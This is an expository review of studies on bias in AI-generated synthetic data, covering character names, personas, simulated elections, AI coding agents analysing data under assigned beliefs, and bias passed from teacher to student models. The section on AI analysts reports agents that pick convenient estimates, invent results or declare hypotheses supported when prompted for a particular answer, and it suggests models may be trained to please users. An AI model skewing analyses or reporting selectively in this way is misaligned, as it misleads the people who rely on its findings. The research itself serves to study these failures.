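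A birth register is an imperfect baseline for fiction because authors often look for unusual names. A collection of human stories would be better. The result varies by language. In Spanish, the top generated name was Leo, at 9.2%, while María accounts for 12.3% of the Spanish register, which covers many years of births. Pooling the models also hides differences between them. Tiber was the second most common name in English only because Gemma, a Google model, used it so often.

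The researchers' main measure, the *Slop Ratio*, does not need a list of suspicious names:

SR = Σ *c*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1))

Here *N* is the number of named characters and *c*ᵢ is the number with name *i*. The result is the probability that two characters picked at random share a name. For example, if four of ten sample applicants are called Elara and the other six all have different names, the probability is (4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or about 0.13. The models averaged 0.073 when they chose names freely.

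Asking the models to avoid clichéd names did not help. Banning each model's 20 most common names lowered the ratio, but other names became common instead, and many were not real names. Llama 3.3 70B had rarely named its characters before the ban, but with the ban it called 78 of them Zorvath. The share of English characters whose names appear in the American register fell from 52% to 20%.

A more elaborate method worked much better, reducing the average ratio to 0.004. The model wrote each story with blanks for the names and proposed five sets of names to fill them, and a program then rejected names that had already appeared too often. For sample data, a developer could avoid the problem more simply by having ordinary code draw names from a real register.

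### A wish for diversity, or a narrowed output?

The names Elena Vasquez, Marcus Chen and Amara Okafor look deliberately mixed, with surnames common in Latin America, China and Nigeria. Post-training could have taught Claude to vary the backgrounds of the people it invents, just as it might have taught a model to offer four gender options. It could also have narrowed Claude's output to a few names. Both could be true, since a model might mix backgrounds within each answer and still produce the same names every time.

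There is better evidence that training narrows the range of what models write. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite several studies in which training on human preferences made models' output less varied, partly because raters prefer familiar text. They also cite work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story about a man called Elias in a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. That leaning came from post-training but doesn't reflect any norm about who should appear in a story. The recurring names Aris Thorne and Elara Voss also fit this explanation, because they don't suggest an effort at ethnic variety.

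Another study gives reason to doubt that models generally favour diverse names. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who had written 9,108 real scientific papers. The prompt gave the models no option to decline, so they often invented authors, and almost every answer was wrong for the least-cited papers. The researchers used surnames to compare the likely ethnicities of the invented authors with those of the real ones.

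The real and invented authors had very similar mixes of names. Chinese names made up 16.2% of the real authors and 17.3% of the invented ones. The overall difference, measured by Cramér's V, was between 0.031 and 0.035, where 0 means the distributions are identical. When Zhong and colleagues counted each distinct invented name only once, English and other Western names were over-represented by a factor of 1.5 to 1.6, while Russian and French names were under-represented. A general preference for diversity would be unlikely to favour Western names in this way.

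However, this task was quite different from inventing an expert, because the models were trying to recall who wrote a paper, and its title and year contain clues. A preference for mixed casts might appear only when the model can choose freely, as it can with sample applicants. Surnames are also only a rough guide to ethnicity.

Three tests could help separate the explanations:

- Have a base model and its post-trained version each continue a staff list or table of applicants, and see whether only the post-trained one favours mixed names.
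- Compare the backgrounds of two people in the same answer with those of people from separate answers. A norm of mixed casts would make people in the same answer differ more than chance predicts.
- Search the post-training data for the names, as Hamilton and Mimno did. A few hundred stories about Elena Vasquez would explain her without any preference for diversity.

### Whole people from a questionnaire

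A *synthetic persona* is an invented person described in some detail, usually including the background that a reader could only guess from a name. Researchers and companies use these personas in place of survey respondents or customers.

In *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026), five models created personas from 826 completed personality questionnaires, each with 24 yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o had filled them in for an earlier study while playing people with an average age of about 19, most of them women. Without seeing those details, each model described a person who fitted the answers, including their age, gender, race and politics. The researchers repeated the process ten times, and each model's averages barely changed.

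| Model | Women | Non-binary | White | Conservative | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 29.2% | 99.0% | 0.1% | 34.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.8% | 0.1% | 88.6% | 0.0% | 16.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.8% | 3.2% | 62.0% | 0.6% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 32.6% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.0% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 42.9% | 37.2% |

Most of the remaining personas from GPT and Claude were political centrists. Across the models, the typical persona was about 30, lived in a large American city and had a professional job. Black people made up less than 1% of every population, and none of the personas was Muslim or Jewish.

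The answers to the personality questionnaires don't come from a real group of people, so there are no correct percentages to compare against. But all five models received the same answers, and the share of women still ranged from 0% to 91%, so the differences must come from the models.

The results are also evidence against the idea that models generally push for diversity. GPT-4o made 29% of its personas non-binary, far more than in any national population, but 99% of them were white. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made only 0.1% of its personas Latino, although Brzozowski and Chung found that an earlier generation of Claude models often named its invented experts Elena Rodriguez. The names a model chooses are therefore a poor guide to the race it will state when a form has a field for race.

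Amidei and colleagues next changed the questionnaires to give every persona the highest possible score for *psychoticism*, a personality trait associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. The share of non-binary personas rose from 29% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers know of no evidence for such a link in real people and warn that the models may be treating minority identities as disorders. Psychoticism is also linked to creativity, and most models gave these personas more creative jobs, so the models may instead have associated the answers with unconventionality, which would still be stereotyping non-binary people.

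Llama 3.1 70B reacted differently, and its share of men rose from 78% to 94%. Models therefore don't inevitably associate the questionnaire with non-binary people. The study included no base models, so the source of the association remains unclear. All five models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

### When the prompt states a person's race

A dataset can have the right number of people from each group and still describe them badly. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) compared synthetic personas with real people's answers about themselves. They recruited 126 Americans, deliberately oversampling minority groups, and asked them six open questions about their character, values and daily life. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V2.5 then answered the same questions while playing a person of the same race. The prompts came in four versions, from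 race alone to a full profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status, and produced 1,512 personas in total.

The real participants wrote mostly about work, family and things they liked. The models' minority personas used words such as "heritage", "resilience" and "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) far more often, while their white personas mentioned hiking and the Midwest. The synthetic texts were also more cheerful. On a scale from −1 to 1, one sentiment classifier scored the Hispanic personas 0.81 on average and the real participants 0.48. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues argue that this positive tone makes the stereotypes harder to notice.

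They also measured how much the texts within each group differed from one another. Each text *i* became a list of numbers *e*ᵢ representing its meaning, and the score was the average distance between all pairs of *n* texts:

Diversity = (2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))) × Σ (1 − cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ))

When the prompt gave only race, the white personas scored 1.684, the Asian ones 1.110 and the Native American ones 1.101. The real participants scored between 1.857 and 1.974 in every group. The formula as printed can't give averages much above 1 for groups of this size, so the published scores must be scaled differently. They are still useful for comparing groups if every group was scaled the same way.

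Every prompt mentioned race, which could explain some of the emphasis on it. People asked to describe themselves get no such reminder, and a model that knows only someone's race has little else to write about. The contrast between racial groups shrank as the prompts gave more detail, but with the full profile it was still about three times as large as among the real participants. The white personas had the same kind of prompt and were much more varied, so the mention of race can't be the whole explanation. A model that writes this way would make the minority applicants in a test dataset more alike than the white ones, even if someone specified the exact racial mix.

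### Why did every state vote Democratic?

Political researchers have used synthetic people to simulate voters. They create a population and then ask a model how each member would vote, and either step can introduce a political lean.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, varied the first step. They sampled 1,000 people for each American state from census data and described them at four levels of detail:

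1. The first level contained only age, sex, race and state, in their real combinations. No model wrote any of it.
2. At the second level, a model added facts such as income, education and occupation, choosing from fixed lists based on census categories.
3. At the third level, the model also added personal matters in its own words, including leisure interests and political affiliation.
4. For the fourth level, the model went back to the census details and wrote a free description of the person.

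A model then read each persona and chose a candidate. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and chose the candidates, the first level came closest to the real 2024 election result. The more the model had written, the further left the vote moved, until every state voted Democratic. Simulations of 2016 and 2020 also moved left, even though those results were presumably in the training data.

The shift extended beyond elections. More detailed personas were more willing to pay extra for an environmentally friendly car and preferred the musical *La La Land* to the action film *Transformers*. A carmaker that used these personas for market research could overestimate demand for electric cars.

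Li and colleagues suspect that the tone of the descriptions caused the shift. The longer descriptions were more positive and emotional, and they mentioned love, pride, family and community often but hardship rarely. Tone might explain the shift at the fourth level. A simpler possible cause at the third level is that the model may write a party preference into the file, which the voting model then only has to read.

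The voting model stayed the same, so the text that a model added must have caused the drift between levels. To check that the drift wasn't specific to one voting model, the team also gave each set of personas to the other models in the study. They found it across models, though all of them could share a tendency to classify cheerful, community-minded people as Democrats. The choice of voting model still mattered, since Yi-34B, a Chinese model they examined separately, leaned clearly to the right.

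### Two Korean simulations that leaned in opposite directions

*Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (Kang, 2026) created 5,000 simulated South Korean voters without using a language model. Their age, sex, region, education and marital status came from census records, details such as occupation from fixed rules, and political views from survey data. The final population was 26% conservative, 48% moderate and 26% progressive, in line with long-term polling. Any remaining lean had to come from the voting model, the description of the election or an error in the population.

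In the 2025 presidential election, the Chinese model Qwen3 overestimated the progressive candidate's share by 11.8 percentage points. EXAONE, made by the Korean company LG, was off by 17.2 points in the conservative direction. Both models simulated votes for the same kind of population, so the gap between them can't come from the personas.

The size of each error is less certain, because the simulation left out a third candidate who won 8.3% of the real vote. If we count only votes for the two main candidates, the progressive one won about 54.5%, and Qwen3's error shrinks to about seven points. By the same calculation, which is not Kang's, EXAONE's error would grow to about 22 points. Kang thinks the missing candidate's supporters would mostly have come from the centre and right, which would leave the original figures closer to the truth.

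Neither model had a constant lean. The table shows the Democratic Party's share of the vote in Qwen3's simulations of five national elections.

| Election | Simulated | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 presidential | 71.3% | 41.1% |
| 2020 parliamentary | 45.5% | 49.8% |
| 2022 presidential | 47.6% | 47.8% |
| 2024 parliamentary | 47.0% | 50.5% |
| 2025 presidential | 61.3% | 49.4% |

Qwen3's results slightly favoured conservatives in both parliamentary elections, where voters chose between parties instead of named candidates. EXAONE's results correctly showed the Democrats winning in 2020, although they leaned strongly conservative in 2025.

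The description of the election had a large effect on the simulated results. In the original simulation of 2017, the centrist Ahn Cheol-soo received 0.9% of the vote instead of the real 21.4%, and most of the missing votes went to the Democratic winner. When Kang rewrote the description without changing the model or the voters, Ahn's share rose to 18.8%. The apparent progressive lean therefore came largely from the model assigning too few votes to a third candidate.

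With a basic prompt, 97% of moderates voted for progressive candidates, but this fell to 59% after Kang added party cues and a fuller description of moderates. That description said moderates were about equally likely to vote for either side, which comes close to telling the model the answer, so the drop doesn't show that the underlying lean has gone.

### Is the lean in the personas or in the voter?

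The American and Korean results are compatible. Persona details written by a model can shift a synthetic population to the left, and the model that simulates the votes can add its own bias, left or right, even when no model wrote the personas.

Llama 3.1 70B produced the all-Democratic map, but its personas do not lean left under every prompt. When it created personas from questionnaires in the personality study, 43% were conservative and 37% progressive. For the map, either the census details led it to write more progressive people, or it wrote a politically reasonable mix of people and then predicted their votes incorrectly.

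Researchers could decide between these explanations by counting the party affiliations in the third-level personas before any simulated vote and comparing them with surveys of real Americans of the same age, sex, race and state. If the personas were already too Democratic, the lean would come from the persona file. If they matched the surveys and the simulated vote still moved left, the lean would come from the voting model.

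A second test would give the model descriptions that real people wrote of themselves and compare its predictions with how those people voted. If the model predicted those votes accurately but still predicted that Democrats would win every state when given synthetic personas, it would be reacting to something in the synthetic text. Running both tests on a base model and its post-trained version would show whether post-training introduced the Democratic lean, which is plausible given the earlier experiments with Democratic and Republican survey answers.

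## Do an AI analyst's leanings change the results it reports?

A model that plays a voter states its choice outright. When a model analyses data, a leaning would have to work through the code. Suppose the firm has used the hiring app for a year, and the owner asks a model whether the firm is less likely to hire women than men. The model writes an analysis script, a program that reads the records and calculates an answer. The owner's question leaves several choices open:

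- the sample, such as whether to include people who withdrew their applications;
- the variables, such as whether "hired" means getting an offer or starting work;
- the *controls*, which are other differences between people that the script holds fixed when it compares them;
- the *decision rule*, which sets how large or how certain a difference must be before the report concludes that the firm favours men.

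### How two reasonable scripts can disagree

Suppose 100 men and 100 women applied, with these invented results:

| Applicants | Men hired | Women hired |
|---|---|---|
| No employment gap | 40 of 80 (50%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Employment gap | 2 of 20 (10%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| All | 42 of 100 (42%) | 31 of 100 (31%) |

One script compares all the men with all the women and finds that the firm's hiring rate was 11 percentage points lower for women. Another controls for employment gaps, so it compares women with men who have a similar record of gaps, and finds that the rate was 5 percentage points higher for women. Both calculations are correct, but the results differ because more women had gaps and the firm rarely hires people with gaps. The right choice of script depends on whether a gap is a fair reason to reject someone. That is a value judgement, but it appears in the script only as a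 variable name in the list of controls.

Human researchers disagree in the same way. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes an earlier project in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

An AI analyst's leanings could affect the number it estimates or the conclusion it draws from that number. In *estimation*, a biased analyst would choose data and methods that push the number in one direction. In *interpretation*, it could leave the number unchanged but overstate or understate what the number supports. Three experiments in 2026 looked for such effects by giving AI agents a *persona*, a description in the prompt of the kind of analyst the model should be.

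### Analysts told to find support

Bertran and colleagues used the red-card data, a trial of whether AI help makes programmers slower, and an American survey on television news and political views. They fixed the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate, and left the rest of the analysis to the agents. Four models, two versions of Claude and two of Qwen, worked under five personas:

1. a neutral expert statistician;
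2. a sceptic who suspects that the hypothesis is false;
3. an enthusiast who is convinced that it is true;
4. an advocate who searches for the most supportive analysis that is still defensible;
5. a stronger advocate, whose prompt made maximum support the main goal and added "I DONT CARE HOW".

Agents with the strongest advocate persona said the hypothesis was supported more often than the sceptics did. The gap ranged from 34 percentage points for the television survey to 66 for the programming trial.

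However, the sceptics and enthusiasts, who had opposite beliefs but were not told to search for a result, differed only modestly. The headline gap therefore mostly measures how closely the models followed an instruction to find support.

An auditor model read the full record of each run and rejected those with serious faults, such as invented results or results for the wrong quantity. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed. The auditor rejected 21% to 23% of runs with the first three personas, but 53% and 57% of runs with the two advocate personas. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in results but did not close it.

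In another test, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the written method of one human team from the red-card project and let them deviate from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so a detailed method can limit how much an analyst's choices change the result.

### Analysts told what to believe

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found much larger effects from beliefs. They chose four disputed questions: how immigration changes public support for welfare, whether coffee is good or bad for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria influences body weight. For each, they wrote two opposing personas, such as a scientist who wants much tougher immigration laws and one who wants them relaxed. Every persona ended with an instruction to analyse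 the data rigorously, and none specified a particular result.

The team ran 20 Claude Code agents per persona. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models, in ten rounds of ten, and then chose one as its main finding. In all four fields, the reported results moved towards the assigned belief. On immigration and coffee, the two sides tended to report effects in opposite directions. On social media and gut bacteria, where the dispute was over whether any effect exists, the believers reported larger effects than the sceptics.

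The agents' results on the immigration question can be compared with people's, because 42 human teams with known views had analysed the same survey. They estimated how much public support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. On average, the estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 points, and those of the agents by 2.0. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years to remove any real relationship, the agents' estimates still differed by 0.8 points, a gap that can only have come from the agents' choices.

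In the agents' logs, the two sides had nearly identical results in the first round. They moved apart as the agents saw their results and revised their methods, and the final choice of one model widened the gap again. One important choice was how to measure immigration. Analyses that used the *stock* of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) had about a ninth of the odds of a positive result, while those that used the *flow* (net migration) had about five times the odds. Agents with the pro-immigration persona used flows more and stocks less.

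Agents with opposing views on immigration also interpreted the same evidence differently. When simple models linked immigration to lower support for welfare, an anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent negative effect. A pro-immigration agent wrote that differences between countries probably distorted the result, and added controls for them. Either response would look sensible in a published paper.

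A separate AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final analyses, and its pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing personas. Panels of three human experts reviewed a sample of 40 and accepted 31 by majority. But the reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen method, so they could not know which 99 alternatives the agent had passed over.

To expose this kind of selection, Miao and colleagues propose the *m-value*, which compares a reported result *t* with the results *T* of many other acceptable analyses of the same data:

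*m* = 2 × min(share of analyses with *T* ≤ *t*, share with *T* ≥ *t*)

If only 1% of the alternatives give a result as high as the reported one, *m* is 0.02. The team used 4,392 of the agents' immigration analyses as the alternatives and calculated *m* for 897 human ones. If the human results were random draws from the same pool, 5% would have an *m* below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The team sees this as a sign of selective reporting. Some of the excess may instead be because about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried.

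### A belief that left the verdict unchanged

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the same immigration survey in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* and got a different result. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each with a neutral prompt, then another 20 times each with a prompt that described the agent as a social scientist who believes immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and favours tougher immigration laws.

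The average estimate barely moved for either agent, going from −0.008 to −0.007 on a standardised scale. Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in five runs, up from two, and Codex did so in four, up from three. These increases are small enough to be chance.

The agents' methods did change, but the evidence that the belief altered them is weak. Claude Code included more countries, and the share of its analyses that included Italy rose by 37.5 percentage points. Codex more often controlled for fixed differences between countries and years. Alizadeh and colleagues describe these changes as a reorganisation of each agent's methods. But no single change was statistically detectable, and the changes in one agent had almost no correlation with those in the other. Ordinary variation between runs could produce the same pattern.

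### Why do the experiments disagree?

| Study | Leaning in the prompt | Result counted | Difference found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | From doubt to an order to maximise support | Each run's verdict | 34 to 66 points |
| Miao and colleagues | Two opposing beliefs | One estimate chosen from 100 | Gaps in all four fields |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | One belief or none | Average of all estimates, and the verdict | None detectable |

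The size of the gap varies with subject matter, as the range in the first row shows, but that can't explain why the other two studies disagree about immigration.

The strength of the persona may be part of the reason. Miao and colleagues' prompt told the agents to "recall your perspective" at the start of every round, and their immigration personas encouraged the agents to trust their own judgement about which findings were credible. The study also compared two opposite beliefs, which should produce a wider gap than comparing one belief with none.

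The studies also gave their agents different amounts of freedom. Miao and colleagues told theirs to vary seven kinds of choice and revise their approach after each round. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) points out that this search was more prescribed than the one in Bertran and colleagues' study, which gave only general instructions. Alizadeh and colleagues required their agents to write a plan before any analysis and use all six survey questions about welfare, and told them not to tune their results. Their prompt also mentioned that an earlier study had found no general effect, which may have pulled the agents' verdicts toward that finding. Agents do not seem to need the freedom to define the quantity being estimated for gaps to appear, because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps after fixing it in advance.

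The most important difference is probably which estimates the researchers counted. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates Claude Code produced, about 53 per run, while Miao and colleagues recorded the single main finding. An agent that ran a balanced set of analyses and then emphasised the most convenient one would change that main finding but not the average.

Miao and colleagues' reviewer rejected only 14% of analyses, about equally on both sides, and Alizadeh and colleagues counted every run, so screening matters less in these studies than in Bertran and colleagues' experiment. There, the auditor removed many of the most slanted analyses, so a user without an auditor would see a wider gap.

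### Do the numbers change, or only the conclusion?

Alizadeh and colleagues also directly instructed the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies. The number of Claude Code runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20, but the share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a change within the margin of error. Codex's supportive verdicts rose from three to five.

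The researchers conclude that the bias was in interpretation rather than estimation. They attribute it to a lack of decision rules such as "support if at least four of the six estimates are negative and significant". Twelve of the 20 Claude Code plans had no explicit rule under this instruction, compared with nine under the neutral prompt.

Missing rules can't fully explain the result. Agents declared support in 18 runs, and only 12 runs lacked a rule, so they must have declared support in at least six of the eight runs with a rule. Under the neutral prompt, they did so in none of the 11 runs with a rule. A written rule therefore gave little protection once agents were prompted for a particular answer, perhaps because an agent can write a lenient rule or ignore a strict one.

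In other settings the estimates themselves move. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, gave 14 models simulated data on hospital prices, in which they had built a known rise after a merger. The neutral prompt asked whether prices rose. Another began "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices". They measured each model's response as

Compliance = (neutral estimate − pressured estimate) / neutral estimate

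If a model estimated a 2% rise under the neutral prompt and 0.5% under pressure, its compliance would be 0.75. Allen and Peterson calculated compliance for each of six hospital departments and averaged the results. They took the estimates from the models' written answers, not from every analysis the models ran, so their measure also includes the effect of selective reporting. The models that were most accurate under the neutral prompt, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were often the ones that shifted most.

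Choosing which of many estimates to present as the main one is partly estimation and partly interpretation, so the two are harder to separate than they look. An auditor would need the full set of estimates, as well as the conclusion, to notice that choice.

### What happens without a persona?

In all three experiments, the leaning came from the prompt. They show that an instruction or an assigned belief can bias an analysis, but not that values from post-training do so when the prompt mentions no belief. The closest available evidence comes from models that produce different results when given the same neutral prompt.

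Gao and Xiao (2026) ran such a test in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, using ten years of trading records for a large American investment fund. They gave six questions about the market to 150 Claude Code agents, 100 running Sonnet 4.6 and 50 running Opus 4.6. To measure how efficient the market was, 87% of the Sonnet agents used autocorrelation statistics, while every Opus agent used variance ratios. The two models' choices differed significantly on all six questions.

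Some of these habits changed the answer. Asked whether trading volume had grown, agents that measured it in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while agents that measured it in shares found a fall of 4.6% a year. Only 60 of the 150 Claude agents used shares, compared with 34 of the 35 Codex agents. A user could therefore get opposite answers depending on which company's agent they asked.

These leanings are stable, but nobody has a moral or political stake in counting shares instead of dollars. They could be habits picked up from the training corpus, or side effects of training on something else. They still show that a model can have a consistent default when writing analysis code, and that this default decides the result, so a trained value could work in the same way.

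Models also differ in how they interpret data. *NIBench* (2026), a brain-imaging benchmark, asked agents to judge whether data supported scientific claims, contradicted them or left them undecided. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both judged 73.1% correctly but tended to make different errors. Claude was too certain 18 times and too cautious 11 times. *NIBench* traced errors to how the agents weighed uncertainty after calculating reproducible numbers. *Taxi* (2026) found something similar in software security, where models that reached opposite verdicts had usually investigated in nearly the same way.

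Two other studies limit what we can infer from such differences. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results can vary between runs of one model with identical settings, so a comparison needs many runs per condition. Differences may also nearly vanish when a task leaves the analyst few choices. On the more realistic of two task sets in *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark on cause and effect, 12 recent models mostly arrived at the same estimates.

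The immigration study offers one check on political leanings. Human researchers who favour immigration tended to report that it increases support for welfare. If Claude Code had a pro-immigration leaning that shaped its estimates in the same way, its estimates in neutral runs should tend to be positive. Instead, 19.3% of them were significantly negative and only 3.8% significantly positive, compared with 22.1% and 19.4% for a sample of human teams. This is evidence against a pro-immigration slant in its estimates, though it covers only one topic and nobody measured the model's own opinion on immigration.

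Even when a model's opinions have been measured, they might not predict much about what it does in other tasks. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a Swiss political questionnaire and then asked how they would vote in real referendums. The models' questionnaire answers leaned left, but their votes matched centrist parties best. Writing an analysis script is even less like answering a questionnaire than voting is, so the answers may predict it less well.

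These experiments may offer clearer evidence of a different trained value, a readiness to give users the answer they seem to want. Allen and Peterson suggest that training on human ratings could reward it, since raters sometimes prefer answers that match their expectations. That would fit the earlier finding that post-trained models take up a value from a prompt far more readily than base models do. If so, post-training makes the model willing to follow whatever bias the prompt suggests. None of these experiments included a base model, so this remains a guess.

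Researchers could test the effect of political leanings directly by training copies of one capable model on opposite opinions, as in the experiment with Democratic and Republican survey answers, and then giving each copy the immigration data with the same neutral prompt. They would need to record every estimate each copy produced, which one it chose to report, and its verdict. If the results differed in line with the copies' training, that would be evidence that a trained value had affected the analysis code, and researchers could use the record to see at which step it did.

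## Do models trained on synthetic data inherit its visible biases?

A slanted dataset can distort another model, because developers often train models on text and records that other models wrote. The hiring app's owner, for example, could use the 500 invented applicants, each marked "hired" or "rejected", to train a program that ranks real people. If the invented decisions were unfair to women, the program's rankings might be too.

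A *teacher* model writes the training data, and a *student* model is trained on it. *Bias inheritance* happens when the student takes on biases that a reader could in principle see in the content of the data. Students can also pick up traits from data that shows no sign of them, which is a different effect.

### How a teacher's output becomes training data

The process usually has four steps:

1. The developer sends the teacher thousands of prompts, sometimes with a few real examples to imitate, and saves the answers.
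2. A program or another model filters out answers that are broken, repetitive or poor.
3. The developer mixes the remaining answers with data from people.
4. The student goes through *fine-tuning*, a round of further training that makes the teacher's answers more probable.

Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, write the goal of the last step as choosing the student's parameters θ to maximise

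average of log *p*θ(*ŷ* | *x*)

Here *x* is a prompt, *ŷ* is the teacher's answer and *p*θ(*ŷ* | *x*) is the probability the student assigns to that answer. The student scores better by matching any regular feature of the teacher's answers, whether correct grammar or a habit of calling nurses "she".

Filtering the training data can also change how the student behaves. In one experiment, the same team collected several answers to each prompt and kept only the one that scored best on a chosen property. Selecting for length made the students' answers up to 116% longer, and selecting for low toxicity reduced their toxicity by up to 40%. Selecting for another property, such as a cheerful tone, could presumably pass that on as well.

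### Students change, but not always towards the teacher

*LLM See, LLM Do* also tested training without such selection. Two teachers, Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, each answered 52,000 general-purpose prompts that were not designed to bring out bias. Three students (the same two models and Llama 2 13B) then trained on the answers.

The students' general performance changed little, but some of their social bias scores changed a lot. After Llama 2 13B was trained on the smaller Llama's answers, its bias score for disability rose from 7.71% to 13.88%, although most of its other scores on the same test improved. Toxicity increased by at least 8% in five of the six pairings.

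Not all of these changes were inherited from the teacher. Some students became less biased even though their teacher was more biased than they were. Shimabucoro and colleagues also cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless material weakened a model's safety training, which could explain the rise in toxicity regardless of the data's source. A test in which the models chose the better of two answers provides clearer evidence of the teacher's influence. Training on another model's output raised agreement between models by up to 13.2%.

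A student model can end up with an exaggerated version of its teacher's social biases, but the teacher's bias scores alone don't predict the student's. This makes the warning in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) look too simple. The survey argues that training on generated data can exaggerate a teacher's biases because the data repeats common views and omits rare ones.

### Adding biased data on purpose

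Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, controlled how much biased data the student received. They varied the *bias ratio*,

γ = |*D*ₐ| / |*D*|

where |*D*ₐ| is the number of synthetic examples and |*D*| is the total number. The ratio was 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%. In the gender experiments, the training set had 3,600 biographies, so a ratio of 5% meant 180 synthetic ones. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was both teacher and student.

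Six of the seven prompts asked for bias, each in a different form. They introduced it through background details or direct comparisons between groups, and either named a group or hinted at one, for example through a person's name. The seventh prompt was neutral and contained no gender cues.

| Task | Effect of adding the synthetic data |
|---|---|
| Identify a profession from a biography | More accurate for men, less accurate for women |
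| Recommend a salary | Higher for both sexes, but usually more so for men |
| Detect misogyny or homophobia | Less accurate, and worse as the ratio rose |
| Detect hate speech and similar, less closely related tasks | Often more accurate at 10% and 20% |
| Write stories about people from different cultures | More negative adjectives for Arabic culture at 20% and 50%, fewer for Spanish |

The experiment mainly shows what happens if the data is biased, rather than how biased a teacher's ordinary output is. The neutral prompt, which is closest to normal use, produced the largest disparities in a further task, recommending people for jobs.

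Li and colleagues blame three kinds of mismatch:

- The model's answers to questions about values differed from those of real people, especially people from Arabic and Chinese cultures.
- The generated data had a different balance of groups. With the neutral prompt, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions.
- The generated text differed from the real text in the model's internal representations.

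These explanations are plausible, but the study did not change one mismatch at a time to see which mattered. The second is also surprising, because the student became worse at recognising women's professions even though the synthetic data contained more women. Someone who only counted the men and women in the data might have expected the opposite.

The team tried one remedy for each mismatch. The first put a warning before each synthetic text that it might be biased, which worked best for gender and for simple classification. The second replaced words that identified a group with a blank placeholder, which helped mainly when only 5% of the data was synthetic. The third added a penalty during training:

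*L* = (average of φ over real examples − average of φ over synthetic examples)²

Here φ is the list of numbers that represents an example's meaning. This penalty worked best for classification and salaries, at ratios of 5% and 10%. It compares only averages, so it can be zero even when two datasets describe men and women very differently. None of the remedies worked across all tasks and kinds of bias.

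A larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini had the opposite result. After the team replaced half of 89,600 biographies with biased synthetic ones, the model recommended lower salaries for men, higher salaries for women, and fewer men for jobs. Li and colleagues suggest that post-training had taught GPT-4o-mini to favour under-represented groups and that the new data strengthened this tendency. If so, fine-tuning amplified a trained value. But Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was also post-trained, so this explanation works only if the two models' fairness training differed. The two experiments also used different amounts of data.

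### How a few skewed records spread through a table

Synthetic data is often table rows rather than text. A developer with only a few dozen real records can put them in a prompt and ask a model for thousands more. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when those records are skewed.

Their measure of *bias shift* starts with a property φ of each record, such as 1 if the applicant is a woman and 0 otherwise. The average of φ over a dataset, written μ, is then the share of women. The bias shift is

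|μ(*D*₍G₎) − μ(*D*₀)|

*D*₍G₎ is the data that the model generates from the skewed examples. *D*₀ is a reference set that the model generates from examples it made up itself. Suppose that, for the hiring app, *D*₀ has 250 women among 500 applicants and *D*₍G₎ has 150 among 500. The bias shift is |0.30 − 0.50| = 0.20.

A dataset can have the right number of women and still treat them unfairly, so the study also used the *statistical parity difference*:

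SPD = P(hired | woman) − P(hired | man)

If the second set marks 45 of its 150 women and 175 of its 350 men as hired, the difference is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20.

In tests on four open models, a group's share of the generated data rose roughly in line with its share of the examples, and the effect was stronger with 80 examples than with 20. The models also copied links between traits. When more of the women in the examples had high incomes, more of the generated women did too, while the rate for men stayed near 50%. One model reproduced a pattern that favoured Black women and white men, which a check of sex or race alone could miss.

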